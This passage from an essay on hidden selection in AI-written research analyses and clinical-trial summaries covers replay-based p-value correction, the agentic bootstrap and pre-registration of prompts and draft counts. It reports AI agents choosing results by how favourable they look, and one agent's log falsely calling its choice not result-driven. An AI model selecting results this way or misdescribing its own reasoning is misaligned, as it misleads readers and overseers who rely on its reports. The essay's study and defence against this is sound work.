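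The researchers gave the scoring step five candidate experiments, then reversed their test scores so that the best candidate had the worst score. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the best candidate 82% of the time and never picked the last-ranked one. Afterwards, it picked the originally best candidate 31.5% of the time and the originally last-ranked one 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less. Both systems were therefore choosing what to report partly by how good the final result looked.

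Luo and colleagues then tested whether an outsider could detect selective reporting. They collected 200 cases, half with it and half without, and labelled them by hand. (They did the same for three other faults, and planted those that the systems rarely produced on their own.) A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each case using a list of warning signs.

| What the detector received | Accuracy | Selection caught | False alarms |
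|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 53.5% | 32% | 25% |
| Paper, logs and code | 70% | 67% | 27% |

With the paper alone, the detector did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Adding the logs and code doubled the number of cases it caught but didn't reduce false alarms. False alarms matter because selection may be much rarer in practice than in the test, where half the papers involved it. If one paper in ten involved selection, the detector with logs and code would flag 31% of all papers, and 78% of those flagged would not involve selection.

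A current model would probably do better with the logs. The 2025 detector's instructions may also have hurt its performance, since, as printed, they end by asking about "data leakage", a different fault. But even a better model can't find information that the paper doesn't contain. One of the warning signs was a test score far above the training score, and a medical summary that gives only a verdict has no scores to compare.

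### Significant findings in data without effects

Gunsilius and colleagues rely on rerunning the agent instead of reading its records. To show the size of the problem, they simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers told four agents that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" for its next study, and let them freely compare outcomes and groups of participants.

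Depending on the agent, 54% to 98% of the reports led with a significant result, whereas a test chosen in advance would be significant about 5% of the time. Nine outcomes at two time points allow 18 comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 60%. The agents could also search through subgroups and control variables.

The request encouraged selection and also included an instruction for the agents to discuss the finding's exploratory nature. A careful reader would treat the answer as a lead to follow up, but the reported p-value would still be wrong.

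### How replaying the agent corrects a p-value

The correction depends on whether the agent would have chosen the same analysis if its result had looked worse. Human analysts can't forget what they have seen and start again, but a new session of an agent begins with no memory of the last one. The procedure has six steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data, chooses an analysis and saves a program that repeats only that analysis. Its p-value is $u$.
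2. The researchers draw random subsamples of the data, for example a tenth of the participants, and run the saved program on each.
3. They call a subsample favourable if its p-value is $u$ or lower, and unfavourable otherwise.
4. They start fresh sessions of the agent on subsamples of both kinds, with the original prompt.
5. Once a session has settled on an analysis, the agent compares it with the original. The two match if they have the same statistical model, outcome, population and null hypothesis.
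6. The researchers calculate how often the agent chose the original analysis again on favourable subsamples ($a_1$) and on unfavourable ones ($a_0$).

These two shares give the selection multiplier $\lambda$ and the corrected p-value:

$$\lambda = \frac{a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0}, \qquad p_{\text{corrected}} = \lambda u$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If there is no effect, an analysis fixed in advance gives a p-value of $u$ or lower in a fraction $u$ of datasets. Among the datasets where the agent chooses that analysis, the fraction is $\lambda u$. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the results, $a_1$ equals $a_0$, so the multiplier is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

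In one application, GPT-6-Luna prepared a brief on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. It tried six outcomes and led with support for the unemployed, because that had "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.0123). Yet its log described looking at the other outcomes as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". In the replays, it chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones:

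$$\lambda = \frac{0.158}{0.0123\times 0.158+0.9877\times 0.064}\approx 2.42$$

The corrected p-value is 0.030. The agent had selected by result, whatever its log claimed, but the finding was still significant after the correction.

The subsamples have to look like genuine data. Gunsilius and colleagues sampled without replacement because an agent might react to duplicated participants. In early experiments, agents detected that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data and spent time trying to reconcile the two, so the researchers changed the documentation to match each subsample.

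### How well the correction works

The replays came close to the exact correction in a test where it could be calculated. The researchers gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions and a rule for choosing among them, then calculated the exact correction by having a computer apply the same rule to 20,000 subsamples. Under one rule, the agent had to report a named analysis if its result was negative and significant, and otherwise the most negative alternative. The exact correction raised the p-value from 0.026 to 0.350, and the replays raised it to 0.366.

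The table below covers agents that chose freely. A corrected result counts as significant only if the upper 95% bound of the corrected p-value is below 0.05.

| Data | Replays per analysis | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no effect | 640 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Three real studies with a fake treatment | 240 | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Simulated, employment up 6.2 points | 240 | 100% | 49.5% |
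| Simulated, employment up 9.6 points | 240 | 100% | 87.9% |

False positives fell to about the intended 5%, but the method also missed real effects. A test of employment chosen in advance would have detected the smaller effect 79% of the time and the larger one 99% of the time.

Individual corrections were also imprecise. In the experiment with 640 replays, the agent returned to its original analysis on only 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of unfavourable ones. It never returned to 19 of the 99 analyses, so these had no estimate. Where the analysis recurred on a favourable subsample, the 95% interval for the corrected p-value was 0.71 wide on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method can control how often false findings pass, but it often provides little information about how strong the evidence for a particular finding is.

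Correcting p-values with replays is also expensive. For the minimum-wage study in the previous section, the researchers ran 3,000 replays to correct one p-value from 0.025 to 0.043, with an upper bound of 0.052. They don't give a price, but at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid for a different agent, 3,000 replays would cost about $5,000 and 640 would cost about $1,100.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selection on the minimum-wage data (a multiplier of 1.00), and it usually didn't lead with the most striking result. But it led with a significant finding in 74% of the simulated trials without effects, so finding no sign of selection on one task doesn't show that a model can be trusted on another.

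### What the correction assumes

The mathematics holds only if nobody chose or revised the prompt in response to the data. If a researcher reads the first answer and then rewords the question, that choice also affects the result, and nobody can rerun it on different data.

The agent's selection must also be stable across sample sizes. An effect that is obvious in 2,000 participants may not show up in 200, so the agent might choose for different reasons on the subsamples. Running more replays would not fix this. The agent must also repeat the same analysis often enough to measure, which is unlikely after a prompt such as "find me something interesting", and it must describe its analysis accurately. For the minimum-wage data, the researchers had a stronger model check whether the analyses matched.

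Finally, the data must consist of many independent units. This is a serious obstacle for evidence synthesis, although Gunsilius and colleagues don't discuss it. The unit in a meta-analysis is usually the trial, and the Cochrane reviews that Yun and colleagues used had 4.8 trials on average, too few to draw a meaningful tenth from. The immigration application used 16 of 46 countries, and the same proportion of the six invented heart trials would be two. The method therefore suits an agent that analyses thousands of individual patients better than one that pools a few published results.

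### Why the agents' own corrections failed

Many agents in the simulated trials counted their tests and corrected for them without being asked. The last three columns cover the reports that led with a significant finding.

| Agent | Led with a significant finding | Median number of tests counted | Applied a correction | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% |
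| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% |

Most of the corrections were too far down in the report to help a hurried reader. The agents never returned the corrected p-value as their main result.

The corrections also depended on a count of tests that changed from run to run. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, it counted from 6 to 194. A valid list would have to include every analysis the agent might have reported on some other dataset, and the replays found 129 of those. A Bonferroni correction for 38 or more tests would already raise the p-value to 1. Gunsilius and colleagues conclude that the agent's list was too short to be valid, even though correcting for it was enough to make the finding non-significant.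 The replay method gave a p-value of 0.053.

Self-correction can therefore also hide real effects. Sol reported the same analysis in 49 simulated trials where the programme did raise employment, and 30 of the findings remained significant after Sol's own handling of multiple tests. The researchers also ranked each finding's p-value among those from 51 runs in which Sol had reported that analysis on data without effects. Under this method, 39 findings remained significant.

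### Comparing a result with other possible analyses

Miao and colleagues propose a different check, the agentic bootstrap. It keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. Agents with opposing beliefs, and others with no stated belief, analyse the same data, and software records everything they try. A second model removes analyses with major errors. The rest form a reference distribution, and the m-value (short for "multiverse value") shows how far out in it a reported result $t_0$ lies:

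$$m = 2\min\{P(T\le t_0),\ P(T\ge t_0)\}$$

Here $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the distribution. An m-value of 0.04 means 2% of the analyses gave a result at least as extreme in that direction.

For the immigration question, the agents produced 4,392 usable analyses for about $100. The middle 95% of their results ranged from a strongly negative effect to a significantly positive one. On average, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of method mattered more than chance variation in the sample.

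The team then compared 897 analyses by human researchers with this distribution. If the human analyses followed it, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. The difference could also arise because people and agents tend to use different methods, since a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried.

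The agentic bootstrap works on any published result, including one by a person who kept no records, but its answer depends on which agents and beliefs are included. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make a very negative result look ordinary without any change to the data or the result.

They also had trouble getting newer models to disagree. In the original study, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 of 37 agents found a significant effect in the direction of their assigned belief, but no agents did with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. This may help explain why other researchers found that stated beliefs had little effect on estimates.

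The two checks can disagree because they measure different things. The finding about support for the unemployed had a multiplier of 2.42, which is clear evidence of selection, meaning that the agent had favoured that analysis when it looked good. But its m-value was only 0.23, meaning that many other analyses would have given a similar result.

### Replaying a summary

Neither team tested its method on written summaries. The check below extends their idea and rests on arithmetic alone.

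Suppose the seller of the invented heart drug publishes the draft claiming that it "reduces risk", and discloses the trial reports, the prompt, the model and its settings. A sceptic runs the prompt 20 more times in fresh sessions. If no draft makes the claim, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the reporting share is about 14%, as calculated earlier. If one draft makes it, the bound is 22%, and if two do, 28%. In each of these cases, the published sentence is probably not what the model usually writes.

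The sceptic could flag a summary when at most one of 20 replays agrees with it. The next table compares an author who generated a single draft with one who kept generating drafts until one stated the effect.

| Reporting share | Flagged if the author searched | Single draft states the effect and is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 74% | 3.7% |
| 0.10 | 39% | 3.9% |
| 0.20 | 7% | 1.4% |
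| 0.50 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The check works well for rare claims. It seldom flags a claim that appears in a fifth of drafts or more, but an author who wanted such a claim wouldn't have needed to generate many drafts to find it. The check flags an honest single draft at most about 4% of the time, however common the claim is among drafts. That rate is low when checking one suspicious summary, but a journal that checked thousands would still accuse some honest authors.

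Discarding drafts doesn't change the pooled p-value of 0.34, so the p-value needs no correction, and replaying a summary can't produce one. The remedy is to correct the sentence, or at least to report that only one draft in 21 made the claim.

An unusual summary can also be the accurate one. If five equal trials are each non-significant but show a clear benefit when pooled, a model prone to vote counting might write "no effect" in nearly every draft. The check would pass any of those drafts but fail an author who rejected them and published a correct one. Readers who have the pooled estimate should therefore compare the summary with it first. Replaying is most useful when nobody has pooled the trials.

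The sceptic also needs to label the replays correctly. A classifier that wrongly finds an effect in 5% of cautious drafts will mislabel, on average, one of every 20. A person can read 20 drafts of 150 words each in about 15 minutes.

### When a replay fails or misleads

Most published summaries don't include the prompt, and without it nobody can repeat the process. A sceptic can still write several neutral prompts and see how often they lead to the published conclusion, much as in the agentic bootstrap. If few of them do, the conclusion is unusual, but the author could reply that the original prompt was different.

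The original model may also no longer be available. Luo and colleagues had to replace part of The AI Scientist v2 with an OpenAI model because its default, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was no longer supported after August 2025. Using a successor is risky, as the vanished effect of assigned beliefs shows. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes might never repeat a false claim that the old one made in half its drafts, and an honest author would then wrongly appear to have selected a draft for that claim.

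Selection among prompts is harder to detect. In an earlier example, four prompts produced the wanted finding in 0%, 0%, 5% and 30% of drafts. If the author discloses only the last prompt, about six of 20 replays will agree with the published summary, and the check will not reveal the selection. The average across all four prompts is under 9%. Testing other reasonable wordings could reveal the difference, but the result depends on which wordings the checker considers reasonable.

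Authors can also edit a draft by hand and present it as the model's work. A replay might expose this, since the model would rarely write the edited sentence, but it couldn't distinguish editing from selection. A rule that requires logs works only if authors can't rewrite them. When Luo and colleagues planted data leakage in their test cases, they changed the code and then altered the logs to match. An author could similarly alter logs to hide editing or selection.

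## What should be fixed in advance and reported?

A reader who suspects hidden selection often has neither the logs nor the original model, so a review team can prevent selection more easily than outsiders can prove it. Baumann and colleagues similarly consider manipulated analyses in labelling tasks almost impossible to tell from legitimate ones after the fact. They recommend that researchers register their model configurations in advance and report every combination they tested. Researchers don't seem to have tested such rules on summaries of clinical trials, so the case for them rests on the arithmetic of selection and on evidence from related tasks.

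### Before the model writes

Many systematic reviewers already register their protocols by depositing a dated copy in a public registry before starting work. A team that wants a model to write its summaries would need to add six settings to the protocol.

| Setting to register | What an author could do without it |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | Reword the question until the model favours the treatment |
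| Model and exact version | Try several models and name only one |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Raise the temperature to get bolder drafts |
| Number of candidates | Keep generating until the wanted claim appears |
| Selection rule | Redefine "best" after reading the drafts |
| Stopping rule | Discard a disappointing batch and start another |

Small details of the prompt and model version matter. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, cite a radiology study in which researchers asked a model for a score used to classify liver images. Changing "calculate" to "determine" in the prompt substantially changed the output. Park, Suh and colleagues also point out that a chatbot labelled "gpt-4o" could be running any of three versions released in 2024, and users would not know which. If the company doesn't reveal the version,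 the team can at least record the date.

A vague plan offers little protection, as Tendal and colleagues found with review protocols. A useful test is whether two people following the plan would keep the same draft from the same batch. They might choose different drafts if the plan were "generate several summaries and select the best", but they would choose the same one if it were "generate 20 drafts and keep the first that passes these checks". Someone, usually a journal editor, also has to compare the finished paper with the plan.

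*A reproducible optimisation protocol for calibrating prompt-based large language model workflows* (Susnjak, 2026) shows how a team can improve a prompt without changing the rules of the task. Software may rewrite the instructions but not the review's criteria, and the team fixes the scoring formula before the final run. In Susnjak's example of screening titles and abstracts, a correct decision earns 1 point, wrongly keeping a study earns 0.4 and wrongly excluding one earns 0. The team then saves the prompt, formula, settings and logs together. Susnjak considers the method less suitable for open-ended synthesis, which may have no stable reference answer. A pooled estimate would provide a reference answer for the main conclusion, but not for the rest of the text.

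Registering the settings takes little work. In 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that produce or support systematic reviews published a joint position on AI that includes a one-paragraph protocol template (Flemyng et al., 2025). The template covers the tool, its version, purpose, any customisation and known limitations. Adding the number of drafts and the selection rule would take a sentence or two.

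### Calculating the target

A fully registered procedure still produces wrong summaries if it selects for the wrong finding. This would happen if a majority vote among the five equal trials set the target finding, because those trials show a clear benefit only when pooled. The team can avoid this by calculating the pooled estimate with statistical software, using it to set the target finding, and giving the model the result to describe.

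Language models can make serious mistakes when they do the calculations themselves. In *Large language models are comparable with commonly used statistical software*, Salzmann, Ramadanov and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 the data for seven outcomes from two orthopaedic meta-analyses, told it which methods to use, and compared its answers with those from R, a standard statistics program. The model got the direction of the effect right for every outcome but made major errors on three of the seven. It tended to underestimate how much the trials differed from one another, which can make an interval too narrow.

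A discrepancy that looks small can matter. For one outcome, R and GPT-5.1 both gave a mean difference of 0.85, but R's interval under the simpler of two models was 0.53 to 1.17, and GPT-5.1's was 0.72 to 0.98. Salzmann and colleagues call this a minor deviation, although GPT-5.1's interval is only about 40% as wide. Narrowing the invented heart drug's interval by the same proportion would change it from 0.80–1.08 to about 0.88–0.99, making the result significant.

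A newer model that writes and runs R code would avoid most arithmetic errors. It could still pick the wrong trials, so the team should save the code and the extracted data. Pooling six trials takes seconds. Extracting the data takes far longer, but a team planning a meta-analysis has to do it anyway.

Two labels, "significant" and "not significant", are too few for a target, because they do not prevent a draft from reading "not significant" as "no effect". A better rule has three parts:

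1. If the interval excludes 1, the draft must state the direction of the effect.
2. If the interval includes 1, the draft must say that the trials do not show a clear effect.
3. The draft may say "little or no effect" only if the whole interval lies within a range that the team fixed beforehand as too small to matter.

Suppose the heart drug's reviewers decided in advance that a change in risk of less than 10% would not matter to patients. The drug's interval extends to a 20% reduction, so a draft with the conclusion "no effect" fails.

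Many reviews have no pooled estimate to use. Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues (2026), in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*, examined 188 reviews whose authors disclosed using AI or other automated tools, and only 64 included a meta-analysis. A team without a pooled estimate could write the conclusion by hand or register another method, such as counting the trials with effects in each direction, which Cochrane's handbook sometimes accepts.

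### Checking the text against the numbers

Someone other than the writing model should then compare the draft with the calculated result. One of the four checks concerns certainty, which reviewers often rate from high to very low using a system called GRADE. For example, they might rate the evidence on the heart drug as low-certainty because the interval is wide and the trials were small.

| Check | Wording that passes | Wording that fails |
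|---|---|---|
| Direction | "The trials do not show a clear effect" | "The drug reduces risk" |
| Size | "The best estimate is a 7% lower risk" | "The drug cut risk by up to 20%" |
| Interval | "From a 20% reduction to an 8% increase" | No interval given |
| Certainty | "The evidence is of low certainty" | "The trials firmly establish" |

The phrase "up to 20%" fails even though the number is in the interval, so a program that only matches numbers would miss the problem. Code can check that the estimate and interval are correct, but a person should judge the verdict and tone, because several model judges may share the same mistakes. A person can read a 150-word summary in less than a minute.

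Checking drafts does not remove the need to limit their number. Suppose the model makes a false claim in 5% of drafts, and the checker wrongly passes one false claim in ten. Then 0.5% of drafts contain the claim and pass. A seller who wants such a draft needs to generate 598 drafts for a 95% chance of getting one, compared with 59 without the checker. But 598 drafts total less than 90,000 words, which cost little to generate.

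With a registered limit of 20 drafts, the seller's chance falls to about 10%. If the team must also keep the first draft that passes, and the checker passes 90% of accurate drafts, the chance of publishing the false claim is about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are random. A seller who learns which wordings the checker misses could have a higher chance of success.

### Keeping the rejected drafts

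Publishing every draft makes it much harder for an author to present a rare one as typical, because readers can calculate the reporting share themselves. A script can save the drafts automatically, and 20 drafts of 150 words fit easily in a supplementary file. Authors should give the count as well as the percentage, since a small batch gives an imprecise estimate of the share. One draft in 20 is compatible with a true share from 0.1% to 25%.

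The record should include abstentions and manual replacements. Suppose a review covers 40 outcomes, no draft passes the checks for 12 of them, and the authors write those summaries by hand. If they report only that the published summaries match the meta-analyses, readers may think the model succeeded on all 40. Recording why each draft failed also helps readers interpret an abstention.

Authors could alter the file before publishing it. They can make this harder by depositing the drafts in a public repository on the day they generate them, or by asking someone with no stake in the result to run the script.

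### A disclosure statement for the heart drug

A technical statement can be short. *Trial Files*, a service that summarises new clinical trials for doctors, gives the model's instruction, a temperature of 0.4, a limit of 1,400 tokens and a setting of $n=1$. However, that setting limits each request to one output and does not limit the number of requests. *Trial Files* also attributes all its summaries to one model, then lists three that it used in succession. A clear statement needs the total number of drafts and the exact model version that wrote the published text.

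For the invented heart drug, suppose that the stray claim still appears in one of 20 drafts, even though the prompt now includes the pooled estimate. The authors could write:

> A language model (Model A, version 2.1) drafted the summary of results. On 4 May we registered our analysis plan, the prompt, the temperature (0.7), the number of drafts (20) and the selection rule. We had tested three earlier prompts, and Supplement 1 contains all the drafts from those prompts. We pooled the six trials in R (risk ratio 0.93, 95% CI 0.80 to 1.08) and gave the model this result. We then generated 20 drafts in separate requests. Nineteen reported no clear effect and one reported a reduction in risk. Our rule was to keep the first draft that passed checks of direction, size, interval and certainty. This was draft 2, because draft 1 left out the interval. Two reviewers compared draft 2 with the R output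 and made no changes. Supplement 2 contains all 20 drafts. None of us has a financial interest in the drug or the model.

The team could have stopped at the second draft, but the other 18 let readers see how consistent the model was. The sentence about earlier prompts is the hardest for an outsider to verify, and an author with something to hide could omit it.

### What current guidelines require

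Existing guidelines would require only part of this statement. The joint position by Flemyng and colleagues applies to authors who publish with Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI or the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. It supports the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations. Authors remain responsible for the whole review, must justify their choice of AI tool, and must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including AI that drafts plain-language summaries or text about the strength of the evidence.

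The position also asks authors to publish prompts and outputs "wherever possible and practical". But it doesn't require them to report how many outputs they generated or the rule they used to choose one, so a team that published only its chosen draft could reasonably think it had complied.

PRISMA is the standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews. Its 2020 version covers automation tools in general, and several groups have tried to add more detail. One extension, PRISMA-AI, was announced in 2022 but was still unpublished in late 2025. It mainly concerns reviews about AI, not reviews that use it.

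Holst and colleagues (2025) proposed another checklist, PRISMA-trAIce, in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*. It covers full prompts, changes to prompts, temperature, the proportion of outputs that people checked, and automated processing of the output before people see it. An author could describe automatic selection under that last item, but could also read it as applying only to formatting.

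The group that oversees PRISMA does not endorse this checklist. Its members, Moher and colleagues (2026), object in *PRISMA-trAIce* that the checklist's developers did not follow the official process and barely explained how they chose the items. Moher and colleagues are leading work on official guidance for AI tools, which could cover the number of drafts and the selection rule.

TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist for studies that develop or test language models in medicine. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to report prompts, the consistency of outputs, and settings such as temperature and the seed (a number that makes random draws repeatable). Only studies that evaluate a model in a healthcare setting have to report protocol and registration details.

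The MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist by Park and colleagues comes closest to covering what authors should report about draft selection. Researchers who follow it report how many times they queried the model, how they combined the answers and why they chose that method. They also summarise how they revised the prompt, and the checklist's developers encourage them to describe failed versions. But the checklist is for studies of a model's accuracy, so authors who use a model to write a review may never consult it. Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026), in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, argue that existing guidelines, including TRIPOD-LLM, do not adequately cover medical summaries, and propose a separate checklist.

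Companies send regulators and health agencies evidence about their own products, so these bodies face the seller's incentive most directly. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates treatments for the health service. Its *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* requires companies to declare their use of AI, explain why they chose the method and describe the human input. If they use AI to estimate treatment effects, they should test how sensitive the results are to their choices and compare the results with those from other methods. Citing the European Medicines Agency among others, NICE also makes companies responsible for ensuring their models and data are fit for purpose, but none of these provisions requires them to count the drafts they generate.

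| Guideline | Intended for | Requires the number of outputs? | Requires the rule for choosing one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position, Flemyng and colleagues | Systematic reviews | No | No |
| PRISMA-trAIce, Holst and colleagues | Systematic reviews that use AI | No | No, unless automated processing includes selection |
| TRIPOD-LLM, Gallifant and colleagues | Studies of language models in medicine | No | No |
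| MI-CLEAR-LLM, Park and colleagues | Studies of models' accuracy | Yes | Partly, through the method for combining answers |
| Position statement, NICE | Evidence that companies and others submit | No | No |

NICE last reviewed its statement in August 2024. Sonabend-Friend (2026), in *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE*, still listed it as current guidance in February 2026, with updates to follow as evidence develops. His slides also describe a possible future in which AI agents carry out whole literature reviews without human intervention. In that case, the number of runs would matter even more than the number of drafts. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case study, notes that detailed technical guidance on reporting AI-assisted reviews for agencies like NICE is still limited.

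### What published reviews disclose

Authors often omit even the details that current guidelines cover. Of the 188 reviews that Bastounis and colleagues examined, only two reported their prompts, and 58% had no registered protocol. In 92%, the authors said they had used the tools only for writing, such as proofreading or improving flow. The joint position generally does not require authors to disclose that they used the tools to improve spelling, grammar or structure. But a model asked to make a paragraph flow better may also change "may reduce" to "reduces", and a short statement about proofreading would not reveal that.

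All the reviews in that sample had an AI statement, so the figures do not show how many authors use AI without mentioning it. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found such statements in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles (2.5%). The rate of AI use was probably higher, but the study could not measure it.

Disclosure is also limited in journals that specialise in evidence synthesis. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 2,271 reviews published by Cochrane, Campbell and *Environmental Evidence* between 2017 and 2024. About 5% explicitly reported using machine-learning tools, mostly to screen studies. Few authors who used software with optional machine-learning features said whether they had turned them on.

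Reporting is incomplete even in studies that test models on review tasks, where the model is the subject. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, scored 229 such studies from 0 to 1 for completeness of reporting. The average was 0.52 overall, but only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about the protocol. For 99.8% of the 440 tasks in these studies, the researchers did not report locking the test data before they started improving the prompt. Readers therefore cannot rule out that the researchers chose the prompt because it did well on the test data.

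The most direct evidence on whether studies report how many times they queried a model comes from radiology. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that only 56 of 246 studies stated this number. Of the 51 that reported repeated queries, 42 explained how they combined the results. Studies therefore failed to report the number of queries more often than those with repeated queries failed to explain how they combined the results.

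Reporting did not improve after the TRIPOD-LLM checklist appeared online in July 2024. The share of studies stating the number of attempts went from 27% to 18%, which could be chance, and the share giving full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. This is a weak test of the checklist, because Suh and colleagues included studies only up to December 2024, and researchers had probably finished many of those studies before they could read the checklist. A fairer test would compare journals that enforce a checklist with journals that only recommend one.

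### Private trials, extra work and useful repetition

The most serious objection to registration is that authors can experiment before they register. Generating new drafts after registration solves part of the problem, because drafts written earlier no longer count. But authors could still test prompts privately and register one that produces the claim they want more often. The calculated target makes this much less useful, since a draft must match the pooled estimate whichever prompt produced it.

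Registering a seed can create a loophole, because an author could privately try seeds until one reliably produced the wanted draft and then register that seed. The team can prevent this by taking the seed from a number that nobody knows beforehand, such as the one the registry assigns to the plan.

It is harder to stop someone from privately rerunning the meta-analysis with different sets of trials and registering the version with the best result. A team can reduce this risk by registering its criteria before extracting any data, but the trials are often already public, and experts may know their results. An independent analyst could repeat the selection of trials, but this would take more time and money.

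The workload is also a fair concern, especially for small teams that use a chatbot through its website. Park and colleagues note that these websites usually give users little or no control over temperature, and may add hidden instructions or carry over information from earlier conversations. Sending requests through a programming interface avoids most of these problems but takes some basic coding. Copyright can prevent a team from publishing prompts that contain full trial reports, but the team could still publish the instructions and a list of the reports.

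A small team could start by recording the total number of drafts and the selection rule, and keeping the rejected drafts in a file. None of this requires special software. Reviews that will influence treatment decisions justify more work. Flemyng and colleagues similarly advise authors to consider who will use a review and how much error those users can tolerate.

Strict rules could also discourage repeated sampling where it would help. If editors treat 20 drafts as a sign of manipulation, authors will generate only one, or falsely claim that they did. For the heart drug, a single unchecked draft has a 5% chance of containing the false claim, compared with 0.6% for the registered procedure with a checker. Journals should therefore require authors to disclose the number of drafts without penalising a high one. Authors could generate more drafts after the registered run to explore other wordings,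 provided they report those drafts separately and keep the registered result.
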